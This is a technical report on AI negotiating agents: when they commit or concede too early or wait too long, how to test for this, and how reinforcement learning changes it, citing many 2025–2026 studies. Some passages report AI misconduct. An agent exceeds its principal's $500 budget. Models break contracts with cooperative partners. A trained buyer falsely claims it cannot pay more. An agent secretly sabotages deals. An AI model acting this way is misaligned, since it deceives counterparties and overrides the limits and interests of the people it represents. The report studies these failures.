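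In this version of Chicken, Alice faces an opponent that predicts her plan perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if she drives straight and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and it doesn't, and −10 if they crash. The opponent swerves if she plans to drive straight whatever she sees, but drives straight if she plans to swerve when she sees it driving straight.

Some opponents may be "crazy", meaning they drive straight whatever Alice plans. If the chance of meeting one is p, always driving straight is worth −10p on average, and being willing to swerve is worth −1. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above one tenth.

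Suppose Alice never thought of crazy opponents, planned to drive straight, and now sees her opponent driving straight at her. A closed-minded agent would keep going, while an open-minded one would ask what probability it should have given to crazy opponents at the outset, without counting what it has just seen as evidence. It would then follow the plan that would have been best given that probability. If Alice is open-minded, she swerves if the probability is 20% and drives on if it is 5%.

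An ordinary opponent can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, it can drive straight to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising would expose her to this trick, but then she would keep driving straight against crazy opponents too. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable plan because, given everything Alice has now thought of, it was the best plan from the start.

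A critic objected that this leaves the commitment race in place, because a rival can threaten the agent, wait for it to realise that unyielding rivals exist, and benefit when it gives way. The answer was that rivals gain only by drawing attention to things the agent would have wanted to consider from the beginning. That is reassuring only if the agent then estimates the probability of facing an unyielding rival well, and it has to do so just after a rival with an interest in the estimate has raised the subject. If the true probability is 5% and the rival can make it look like 20%, Alice may swerve when she shouldn't. An agent should take the figure from a source its rival can't influence, such as its principal's records of past negotiations.

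The threshold also depends on what is lost when commitments clash. If a buyer has committed to pay no more than 250 and then realises that some sellers can't go below 280, it should revise its limit only if more than 60% of sellers are inflexible. This is the same threshold as for deciding whether to look at a seller's commitment.

### Final approval by the principal

An AI negotiator buying for a principal can agree to terms subject to the principal's approval. The agent can then bargain at full speed, and the deal doesn't become binding until the principal has had time to think. But the seller can sell to someone else in the meantime unless it promises to hold the terms open. That promise gives the buyer a free option, and the seller may want a higher price in return. The seller may also hold back a concession if it expects the principal to ask for one more before approving.

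Needing approval can also strengthen the agent's position. *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) shows that a group can win a larger share by requiring more than a simple majority to approve a deal, at the risk that a minority will reject a good one. Suppose five owners would pay at most 250, 260, 270, 280 and 290 for the machine, and the seller names the price. The seller can charge 270 if three votes are enough, but only 260 if four are needed. If the seller won't accept less than 265, however, the four-vote rule blocks a sale that three of the owners wanted.

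Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, likewise find that a group's share rises with the majority it requires, and that the group's size makes no difference. The University of Utah illustrates their work with a treaty between the United States and Mexico that needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators. This requirement limited Mexico's ability to play the American states off against each other.

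Evidence from real negotiations that limiting a negotiator's flexibility helps is weaker. European Union treaties need two-thirds approval in both chambers in Germany, but only a simple majority in one chamber in Britain (Koenig and Slapin 2004). If such limits always helped, Germany should have had an advantage. Yet Hug and Koenig (2002) report that a well-known collection of case studies found hardly any general support for the simple form of this hypothesis. A strict approval rule can exclude good deals along with bad ones. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, notes that agents with restricted flexibility can also cause inefficient delays.

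A limited mandate is less persuasive when the agent can easily get it changed. If the agent may pay up to 240 and its principal answers messages within five minutes, the seller will ask for 250 and tell the agent to check. The limit is then another commitment that is easy to escape. If the principal is as hard to reach as the board in Schelling's example, the limit is firm, but nobody can correct it if the seller turns out to have a bid of 250 from another buyer. A principal can keep some firmness and some flexibility by refusing to review the limit unless the seller first documents a higher bid.

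### Matching the form to the situation

| Situation | Suitable form | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The other side will agree now, but the agent isn't sure what the deal is worth | A contract with penalties for leaving | Each side stays in a bad contract, hoping the other will pay to leave |
| The agent doesn't know the other side's fallback, and the other side can prove it | A firm demand with an exception for proof | Forged proof, or honest parties with no proof to offer |
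| Each side has private facts that would help a deal but that the other could misuse | Disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment | Neither side can verify the other's code |
| Both sides may commit before hearing from each other | A waiting period before commitments bind | A side binds itself somewhere else |
| One option may be best for both, but each side insists on its favourite | A compulsory wait after disagreement | The sides cancel the wait, or endure it when their interests really conflict |
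| The agent may have overlooked a kind of opponent | A plan it can revise when a new possibility comes to mind | A rival raises the possibility to make the agent yield |
| Only the principal can settle the last questions | Agreement subject to approval | The other side deals with someone else in the meantime |
| The agent knows its best limit but would be pressed to exceed it | A limited mandate that is hard to change | A good deal just beyond the limit fails |

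## Testing whether an AI negotiator commits too early

Whatever form a commitment takes, an agent makes it too early if, at that moment, waiting has a higher expected value than committing. The size of the mistake is the difference between the two expected values.

In the rival-bid example, the buyer gets 60 by committing at once. If it waits, it expects 75 when the seller stays idle and 20 when the seller commits first. If the seller has a 10% chance of committing first and delay itself doesn't reduce the payoff, waiting yields 69.5 on average, 9.5 more than committing at once.

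The outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent committed too early. At a risk of 40%, waiting is worth only 53, so the buyer is right to commit and take 60. Half the time, the seller will have had the lower bid and would have accepted a demand for 90, so a reader of the log will see 30 lost even though the agent chose well. If the buyer commits at a risk of 10%, it should have waited, even if the seller happens to have the higher bid and 60 was the most the buyer could have got.

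By the same comparison, an agent accepts too early if the offer is worth less than continuing to negotiate, allowing for the chance that the other side withdraws it. An early offer does harm in a different way, by giving away information and making it hard to ask for more later. Studies of language models have mostly measured offers and acceptances, so they are only indirect evidence about binding commitments.

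### Varying the reasons to wait

One way to test for the fault is to run the agent through simulated negotiations in which the tester knows when it should commit. The tester varies the pre-emption risk, the cost of delay and what the agent can still learn. For the rival-bid example, the waiting rule gives these limits:

| What the buyer learns by waiting | Cost of delay | Commit if the risk is above |
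|---|---|---|
| The rival bid | 0 | 27% |
| The rival bid | 4 | 20% |
| The rival bid | 8 | 13% |
| An answer that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 13% |
| An answer that is right 80% of the time | 4 | 4% |
| An answer that is right 60% of the time | 0 | 0% |

A tester could run each row at ten levels of risk, from 5% to 50%, with 100 negotiations at each level, for a total of 6,000. A perfect agent would always wait when the risk is below the limit and always commit when it is above. A real agent will probably switch gradually, so the tester can record the risk at which it commits half the time.

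Checking whether this switching point changes from row to row is especially important. An agent that switches at 13% in every row would seem to choose well in two of them, but it would be ignoring both the cost of delay and the value of the information. An agent that switches at 20%, 14% and 8% in the first three rows commits too early in each, but it does respond to the cost of delay, so its builder may only have to correct a consistent bias.

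The tester should also count commitments that come too late, since otherwise an agent that never committed would get a perfect score. In the last row of the table, nothing the buyer could learn would change its demand, so it should commit at once if waiting carries any risk. An agent that waits in that case is probably waiting out of habit.

Some mistakes lose much more than others. When the buyer can learn the rival bid at no cost, committing early loses 12.25 on average at a risk of 5%, but only 1.25 at a risk of 25%. Waiting at a risk of 50% loses 12.5. The tester should therefore add up the losses as well as count the mistakes, with separate totals for committing too early and waiting too long. Otherwise, an agent that is hasty in some negotiations and slow in others could seem to have no bias.

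The simulator also has to detect when the agent has bound itself. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had agents make formal offers through one command and send messages through another, because it is often unclear whether a price mentioned in conversation is a real offer. A test of commitment needs one more command, which binds the agent to a limit. The simulator must block any later offer or acceptance beyond that limit. The tester should not count a limit announced only in a message as a commitment.

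### Replaying the moment of commitment

A second test can use negotiations where nobody can calculate the best moment to commit. The tester saves everything the agent had seen up to the point when it committed, then lets it think longer and decide again. If the agent now waits or chooses a different demand, the tester counts that as a reversal.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions will change even without more thinking. Suppose 10% of commitments change when the agent decides again with its original thinking budget, and 35% change with ten times that budget. The extra thinking then accounts for about 25 of those 35 percentage points.

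The tester should run both sets of replays at the same time, on the same version of the model. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) found that results for one commercial model differed between two periods a few months apart. For another model, they could not reproduce the original results at all on a replacement service, and they left those runs out.

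A reversal doesn't prove that the agent should have waited, because the new decision may be worse, so the tester has to compare the payoffs. The replay also pauses the negotiation, whereas a real seller could have committed during the extra thinking. Suppose more thinking raises the buyer's average payoff from 60 to 65, but the buyer gets only 20 if the seller commits first. The extra thinking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the seller commits during it is below 5/45, or about 11%.

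The tester can find late commitments the same way, by replaying moments when the agent chose to wait. If more thinking often leads the agent to commit, it may have waited without a good reason.

### Finding the cause

An agent may commit too early because it overestimates the pre-emption risk, or because it knows the risk but still acts badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures in a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Agents bargain over a price with a simulated opponent that follows fixed rules and has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. Since the testers know all of these, they can calculate a reference policy to compare the agent with.

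They also run the same negotiations while giving the agent different amounts of information about the opponent. In one version, the agent has to judge the opponent from its prices and messages. In another, it receives the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden traits, and in a third it learns the traits themselves. If the correct probabilities improve its results, it was judging the opponent badly. If it still falls well short of the reference policy when it knows the traits, it has trouble acting on what it knows.

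Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 negotiations each. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won and how well they judged their opponents. The share of negotiations that end in a deal is therefore a poor measure of how well a strong model bargains.

TERMS-Bench measures offers and acceptances, and it has no command that lets a negotiator bind itself to a demand. But it makes early offers partly irreversible, because each new offer must be at least as generous as the last. A buyer that opens at 240 can't later offer 220, though it can go up to 250.

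A tester could test commitment the same way by not telling the buyer when the opponent will commit. At a pre-emption risk of 10%, a buyer that always commits at once gets 60, while the best policy gets 69.5. If telling the buyer the true risk raises its average to 69, the buyer had been misjudging the risk, but if its average stays near 60, a better estimate of the risk won't help.

Language models sometimes fail to use information they have. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. Agents that kept trust scores identified the saboteur within a few games, but their results did not improve significantly unless their instructions explained how to use the scores. With that explanation, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. A negotiator that correctly estimates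 the pre-emption risk may likewise need instructions on how to use that estimate.

### Accepting too soon

Bergemann and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the effects of patience. They had five models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) bargain over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings each negotiated over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds.

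The most successful model asked for far more than its cost and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. Agents that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as buyers. Models whose negotiations lasted more rounds also tended to do better.

These are correlations, and negotiators in this experiment lost unusually little by waiting. A deal was worth as much in round nine as in round one, and neither side could bind itself while the other waited. The results are good evidence that some models give way too soon when they have little to lose by continuing, but they don't show how the same models would behave if a rival might commit first. All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

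In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. The models rarely accepted a loss in these cases. As sellers, they did so between 0% (o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of the time, and as buyers, at most 0.4% of the time.

Bergemann and colleagues also found that weaker models did well only when the two limits were far apart, which left room for mistakes. A test for early commitment should therefore include negotiations where the limits are close together.

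Breaking a limit is a different fault from committing at the wrong time, although the two can look alike. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The usual price was about $1,000, and the agent bought one for $900. A program that blocked payments above $500 would have prevented this, but it would not have helped the agent decide whether to accept $490 or wait for $450.

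An AI negotiator might concede early because its developers trained it to be agreeable. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point to research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the person it is talking to seems to want. They suggest that a sycophantic model might concede early even when it can work out a better strategy. The replay test could help check this hypothesis, because a model that concedes out of agreeableness might do so again however long it thinks.

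### Taking too long to agree

Language models look too slow when measured against a benchmark that penalizes delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Each extra round reduced the value of a deal. In theory, rational negotiators should agree within two rounds, and in 1.25 on average. The language models averaged 2.98 rounds in the main experiment, where each model bargained against a copy of itself.

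| Negotiators | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus, before delay | Share left after delay | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The baseline models agreed soonest, and in nearly a fifth of negotiations one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The flagship models found better contracts but took so long that they gained about the same value as the baselines. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max both captured over 98% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. GPT-5.2 needed 2.68 rounds and kept 76.9% after delay, while Qwen3-Max needed 3.75 and kept only 50.8%.

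Liang and Xu also varied the cost of delay and told both agents what it was, so this part of the study is close to the first test above. The models took an average of 3.39 rounds when each round cost either side 10% of a deal's value, and 2.63 when it cost the buyer 60%. This change was in the right direction but much too small, because at 60% a round, a buyer who agrees in the third round keeps only 16% of what the same deal would have been worth in the first.

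Each agent deserves only part of the blame for this delay. The benchmark assumes that both sides bargain perfectly, and an agent that receives a poor first offer may be right to refuse it. Liang and Xu also treat the discounting as a stress test, because a round between two programs takes seconds and the principal may lose almost nothing by waiting. They measured when the agents agreed and on what terms, but neither side could bind itself to a demand.

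#### Deadlines on a clock

Agents can also wait too long because they lose track of time. Sehgal and colleagues gave pairs of agents four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer, including salary, signing bonus and start date. In one version, the agents learned only the total time at the start, while in the other they also saw the time left at every turn.

Two agents built on GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when given only the total time, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when given the remaining time. They made offers of almost the same value in both versions but accepted them far more often in the second. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so it was clearly able to reach agreements.

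People tend to settle as a deadline approaches, but these agents often let it pass, which this report counts as accepting too late. The study did not measure binding commitments, but the problem would affect them too, because an agent that doesn't track how long it has been thinking can't estimate the risk of pre-emption well. A tester should run the agent against a real clock as well as a count of turns.

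A change that helps one model may hurt another. Sehgal and colleagues later told agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves before each decision. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, to the nearest percent.

| Model | Told only the total | Shown the time left | Told to estimate the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |
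| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |

Reminding GPT-5.1-chat-latest at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency worked better than giving it a countdown. The reminder never changed, so it carried no information about the time left, and the agents may have been responding to its tone. A seller could use much the same sentence to hurry a buyer, so the tester should include false warnings and check whether they make the agent commit earlier.

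### First offers and first proposals

The problem is an agent that doesn't change its offer when it should. An extreme opening offer is not necessarily a mistake, since the best negotiator in the Yale experiment started with one and then moved away from it. *LLM Rationalis?* compared the timing and rigidity of offers made by people and by four language models. People adapted smoothly to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models opened at the extremes of the possible range and aimed for fixed points, whatever their bargaining power.

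An agent like this acts as if it had committed before learning anything, but it gets none of the benefit of a credible commitment. To test for this, a builder could reveal something important halfway through the negotiation, such as a new rival bid, and see whether the agent changes its target.

An agent choosing among several sellers can also stop looking too soon. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that agents in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace tended to favour the first proposal they received. A tester can check for this early acceptance by changing only the order in which proposals arrive. Suppose three sellers ask for 240, 250 and 260 in random order. A buyer that always takes the first proposal pays 250 on average, while one that waits for all three pays 240. The tester should also vary how long each proposal stays open, because taking the first one is sensible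 if it is about to expire.

### Whether more thinking helps

Many models can run with or without written reasoning before they answer. Sarker and colleagues tested agents both ways in negotiations where four of the five parties had to accept a proposal, and an agreement was invalid if a party had accepted less than its fallback. Reasoning made the agents less willing to agree, but much better at refusing bad deals.

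| Model | Reasoning | Agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% |

With reasoning, both models reached fewer agreements but more valid ones, so the total number of agreements is a misleading measure of performance. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share of negotiations that ended in a valid agreement rose from about a third to about four fifths. This is the clearest evidence here that a lack of thinking leads to early acceptance, though it doesn't show whether reasoning also helps a model win a larger share of the surplus.

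These agents had a limited number of rounds but no time limit. When Sehgal and colleagues gave negotiators a time limit, reasoning could prevent a deal. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with reasoning switched off, whether or not it could see the time left. With reasoning on, it reached no deals when it knew only the total time, and reached a deal in 3% of negotiations when it could see a countdown. It wrote about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before each message, so it ran out of time after very few turns.

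More reasoning barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 close deals. With a countdown, its deal rate was 0% without reasoning, 3.7% at a medium reasoning setting and 1.3% at the highest. Because these rates are so low, Sehgal and colleagues suspect that its main difficulty was with the negotiation itself.

More thinking reduced bad acceptances when there was no clock, and reduced the number of deals both with and without a clock for some models. If an agent will face a clock in use, its builder can't choose a reasoning setting from a test without one. General negotiating ability doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet deadlines. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school cases and found that the best agents performed at the level of MBA students. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, however, missed nearly every deadline on a clock, though it was almost perfect under turn limits.

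### Agents that trade for real people

In all these experiments, the agent knew exactly what its principal wanted, because the researchers had written it down. In practice, an agent may commit too early because it hasn't asked its principal what they want. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when an agent commits without asking. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude, its AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them, with $100 each, and could not consult them before closing a deal.

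In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent might have avoided this purchase, whatever the price, by asking him a single question.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and a buyer talked the price down to $35. Opus's higher price may have come from a better opening offer, from letting buyers compete, or from both.

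The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent settles too soon. Project Deal recorded the final deals, which the employees had agreed in advance to carry out, but didn't measure whether waiting would have been better.

In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their tastes. Their agents then traded the books. To check how well each agent understood its person, Anthropic compared how the two ranked ten books. They agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

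The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Like Project Deal, this experiment provides evidence about the quality of the final trades but did not test binding commitments.

For an agent in this position, a replay that allows only more computing could miss the main problem. The agent might think for ten times as long, choose the same book again and appear to have been right to commit. The tester should therefore add a version in which the agent can first ask its principal a question. If the agent's decisions change much more often after an answer than after extra computing, the builder should give it time to ask.

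## Training an AI negotiator to wait when waiting pays

If tests show that an agent commits too early, its builder can try to correct this with reinforcement learning. The agent plays many simulated negotiations, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more frequent. Whether this teaches good timing depends on what the agent can do in the simulation and whom it bargains against.

### Setting up the problem

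At each step, the agent decides what to do based on its state, which is everything it knows so far. A buyer's state includes the messages and offers, its principal's limit, the time left, the results of its inquiries, and any commitments either side has made, but not the seller's limit.

The agent then chooses whether to think, make an offer, accept the seller's offer, or commit to a limit. Once it commits, the simulator rejects any offer beyond that limit.

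Simulators often pause the other side while a language model writes private reasoning between turns, so the agent never learns that thinking risks pre-emption.

The agent receives its reward at the end of the negotiation. The reward is the principal's gain from the deal minus any losses from delay and computing, so an agent that gets no deal scores zero or less.

In the rival-bid example, the buyer's one important choice is whether to take 60 immediately or think first. Thinking first yields an average of 75 if the seller stays idle and 20 if it doesn't.

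### How training can teach haste

An agent learns only from what it tries. Several of the studies below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and makes the choices from better-than-average runs more likely. Suppose an untrained buyer waits to think in 2% of negotiations, and the method compares eight runs at a time. In about 85% of these groups the buyer never waits, so it learns nothing about waiting from them.

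The few runs that include waiting can give a misleading estimate of its value. At a pre-emption risk of 10%, waiting is worth 69.5 on average, but a single attempt may yield 90, 60 or 20. After ten attempts, the average still has about an 8% chance of being below 60, which would make waiting look worse than committing.

The buyer also has to learn what to do with the information. An untrained buyer might discover that the rival bid is low and still demand 60. For that buyer, waiting is worth only 56 at a 10% risk, so training correctly discourages it. If the buyer then stops waiting altogether, it never learns to demand 90 when the bid is low.

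Many learning algorithms can make this worse because they discount a reward more the more steps it takes to arrive. At a discount of 5% a step, three steps of thinking reduce a reward of 69.5 to 59.6, so the buyer learns to commit at once even though its principal loses nothing by the delay.

### Training against the wrong rivals

Even an agent that learns perfectly can learn the wrong timing, because the best choice depends on how often its rivals commit first. The table shows the results when the buyer trains in one setting and then works in another.

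| Training | What the buyer learns | Payoff at a 10% risk | Payoff at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals pre-empt half the time | Commit at once | 60 | 60 |
| Rivals pre-empt 10% of the time | Wait | 69.5 | 47.5 |
| Both kinds, which the buyer can't tell apart | Commit at once | 60 | 60 |
| Both kinds, which the buyer can tell apart | Wait at 10%, commit at 50% | 69.5 | 60 |

A buyer from the first row loses 9.5 when it meets the slower rivals, and one from the second row loses 12.5 when it meets the faster ones.

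Varying the opponents isn't enough to fix this, as the third row shows. If half the rivals are fast and half are slow, the average risk is 30% and waiting is worth 58.5, so a buyer that can't tell them apart still commits at once. The simulation also has to include signs of the risk, such as a seller that has already funded an escrow account, and these have to resemble the signs the agent will see in real negotiations.

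Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, can create a hasty opponent by accident. Suppose the buyer moves first and the untrained seller chooses at random between thinking and committing. If the buyer waits, the seller commits first half the time, so the buyer learns to commit at once. Once the buyer always does this, the seller never gets the chance to commit first, and the buyer won't find out if the seller has become slower to commit.

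Deadlines also need to vary during training. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained agents to reach agreement through dialogue with frozen copies of themselves and found that shorter turn limits caused many more failures. An agent trained only on ten-turn negotiations may not know how to negotiate in four turns.

Two recent tests could serve as simple training exercises. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can take a reward of 1 at any step, which ends the game, or get 2 by waiting 20 steps. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses a similar game in which agents may also see what their peers do. Waiting always earns more in these games, so an agent could master them by never claiming early. A builder could add a chance at each step that the game ends with no reward. At the start, an agent should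 then wait only if that chance is below about 3.4% per step.

### Learning to bargain for longer

Economists have used reinforcement learning to train an agent that bargains more patiently than people do. In *Optimal Bargaining on Ebay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Green and Plunkett describe training neural networks to imitate human buyers and sellers on eBay, then training an agent to bargain as well as possible against them. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) reports that, as a buyer, the agent opened lower than people did and bargained for longer. As a seller, it inferred from a buyer's offer how much the buyer would pay and how desirable the item was, information that human sellers ignored.

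An agent can train against realistic simulated sellers built from sales records without risking anyone's money. But these simulated sellers respond as people did when low opening offers were less common. Real sellers might respond differently if thousands of buyers started using the agent's strategy.

#### The April 2026 study

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy products. A program can calculate a verifiable reward from the outcome, without a person judging the conversation. Here, the reward was the share of the surplus that the buyer won. Ending without a deal scored zero, and offering more than the budget or breaking the format scored −1. In some negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the buyer also had to learn to walk away.

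The seller was another copy of the same model, but only the buyer was trained. The simulator blocked any seller reply that went below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from such a mistake. Each negotiation lasted at most six turns, and each training iteration used 512 negotiations. The buyer trained on 802 products, and Liu and colleagues tested it on 128 others.

Its behaviour changed in four phases:

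- **Iterations 0 to 12.** The buyer stopped opening near its budget and began with very low offers.
- **Iterations 12 to 20.** The offers became too low, the seller kept refusing, and more negotiations ended without a deal.
- **Iterations 20 to 30.** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals.
- **Iterations 30 to 60.** It lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking for longer, and still closed about 90% of possible deals.

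In one test, the model played a buyer with a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and falsely told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted.

The table compares the trained model with larger ones. The reward in the last column comes from negotiations against GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer had never faced.

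| Buyer | Reward, usual seller | Deals, usual seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 |
| Same model before training | 0.01 | 73% | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 0.34 | 91% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking, 671 billion parameters | 0.32 | 92% | 0.12 |

With the usual seller, the larger models closed about as many deals as the trained buyer, so they scored lower mainly because they paid more. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer still scored highest, but it reached a deal only 75% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. The trained buyer's skill at bargaining with the usual seller only partly carried over to a different one.

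This is good evidence that training can stop a model from giving in too soon. The second phase also shows that training can make an agent hold out too long before it learns to concede.

The study provides much less evidence about when to commit. A deal was worth as much on the sixth turn as on the first, neither side could bind itself to a demand, and the seller never acted while the buyer was thinking. Longer conversations therefore carried no penalty until the turn limit. Varying the penalty for delay, as in the earlier test, would show whether the buyer had learned to judge the value of waiting or just to keep negotiating.

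### Searching before a binding sale

A follow-up from July 2026 comes closer to the problem of early commitment. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to deal with three buyers in separate conversations. A sale to one buyer was binding and ended the talks with the others. The seller could send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer, so it had to decide how long to keep looking before it sold.

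The three buyers had a low, a medium and a high budget. All opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first bids revealed little about how much they could pay. The seller had to make counter-offers and see who raised their bid.

The seller first learned not to sell below cost. From update 12 to update 30, it closed more deals but contacted fewer buyers (an average of 2.05, down from 2.30) and was still poor at finding the buyer with the most money. After update 30, it began contacting more buyers again and got much better prices. Stopping training at update 30 because deals were rising would have produced an agent that sold too soon.

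The next table compares the trained seller with the same model before training and with GPT-5.1. The reward is the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller captured, with the same penalties as before. The unfamiliar market had five buyers, nine messages, different buyer models and no control over opening bids.

| Seller | Buyers contacted, of three | Deals made with the richest buyer | Reward, familiar market | Reward, unfamiliar market |
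|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.47 | 99.5% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Same model before training | 2.39 | 57.1% | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 2.94 | 38.2% | 0.12 | 0.40 |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every buyer but usually sold to the wrong one. It searched enough but made poor use of what it found. Rewarding an agent just for asking more questions could cause the same problem.

In the unfamiliar market, the trained seller's deal rate fell from 83% to 71%. Another model closed 96% of its deals there, so the trained seller missed a possible sale in at least a quarter of negotiations. Liu and colleagues describe the trained seller as selective. It still earned the highest reward, but it may have lost some of those sales by holding out too long. Its advantage over the other models also shrank, partly because the richest buyer now made the highest opening bid 64% of the time.

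The buyers did nothing while the seller talked to someone else, and none could commit to a price. No published study appears to have trained an agent to choose between thinking longer and committing when a rival may commit first. The closest studies show that training can teach a model to bargain for longer and to compare buyers before a binding sale. The remedies below are therefore based on related experiments and the example's arithmetic.

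### Practising what follows a commitment

Work on contracts between learning agents suggests how to ensure that an agent experiences waiting. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree to binding transfers of reward. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. If a contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, a lone defector gets −1.5 instead of 0, so both players do better by cooperating.

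They prove that if the agents can choose from enough contracts and can see the whole state of the game, every equilibrium that rules out empty threats gives the group the largest possible total payoff. The proof assumes that only one agent proposes contracts, and that agent takes the whole gain. If two or more agents can propose, the result may fail.

Learning which contract to propose is difficult in the same way as learning when to wait. An agent can't judge a contract until the others have learned how to behave under it, and they can't learn this until someone proposes it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents play under randomly drawn contracts first, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. This two-stage training did at least as well as training a single controller for all the agents in most of the harder games, including some where ordinary training did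 badly. It did worse than ordinary training in a simple investment game, where the best behaviour was easy to find.

A builder could train a negotiator the same way. In the first stage, the simulator would make the buyer think for a random number of steps, so that it learned how to use a rival bid once it knew the amount. The buyer would choose how long to wait only in the second stage, when waiting at a 10% risk would be worth 69.5 to it instead of 56.

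The agents in this work could not break a contract, because it changed their rewards automatically, but language models can break theirs. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate catering contracts and then carry them out while prices changed and food spoiled. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, depending on the model. Instructions or incentives not to break contracts reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less.

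Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, found that models could cooperate better under contracts they negotiated themselves than through ordinary trading. But the same models often handled uncertainty badly when they wrote the contracts. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and the models seldom added clauses for unexpected events unless prompted.

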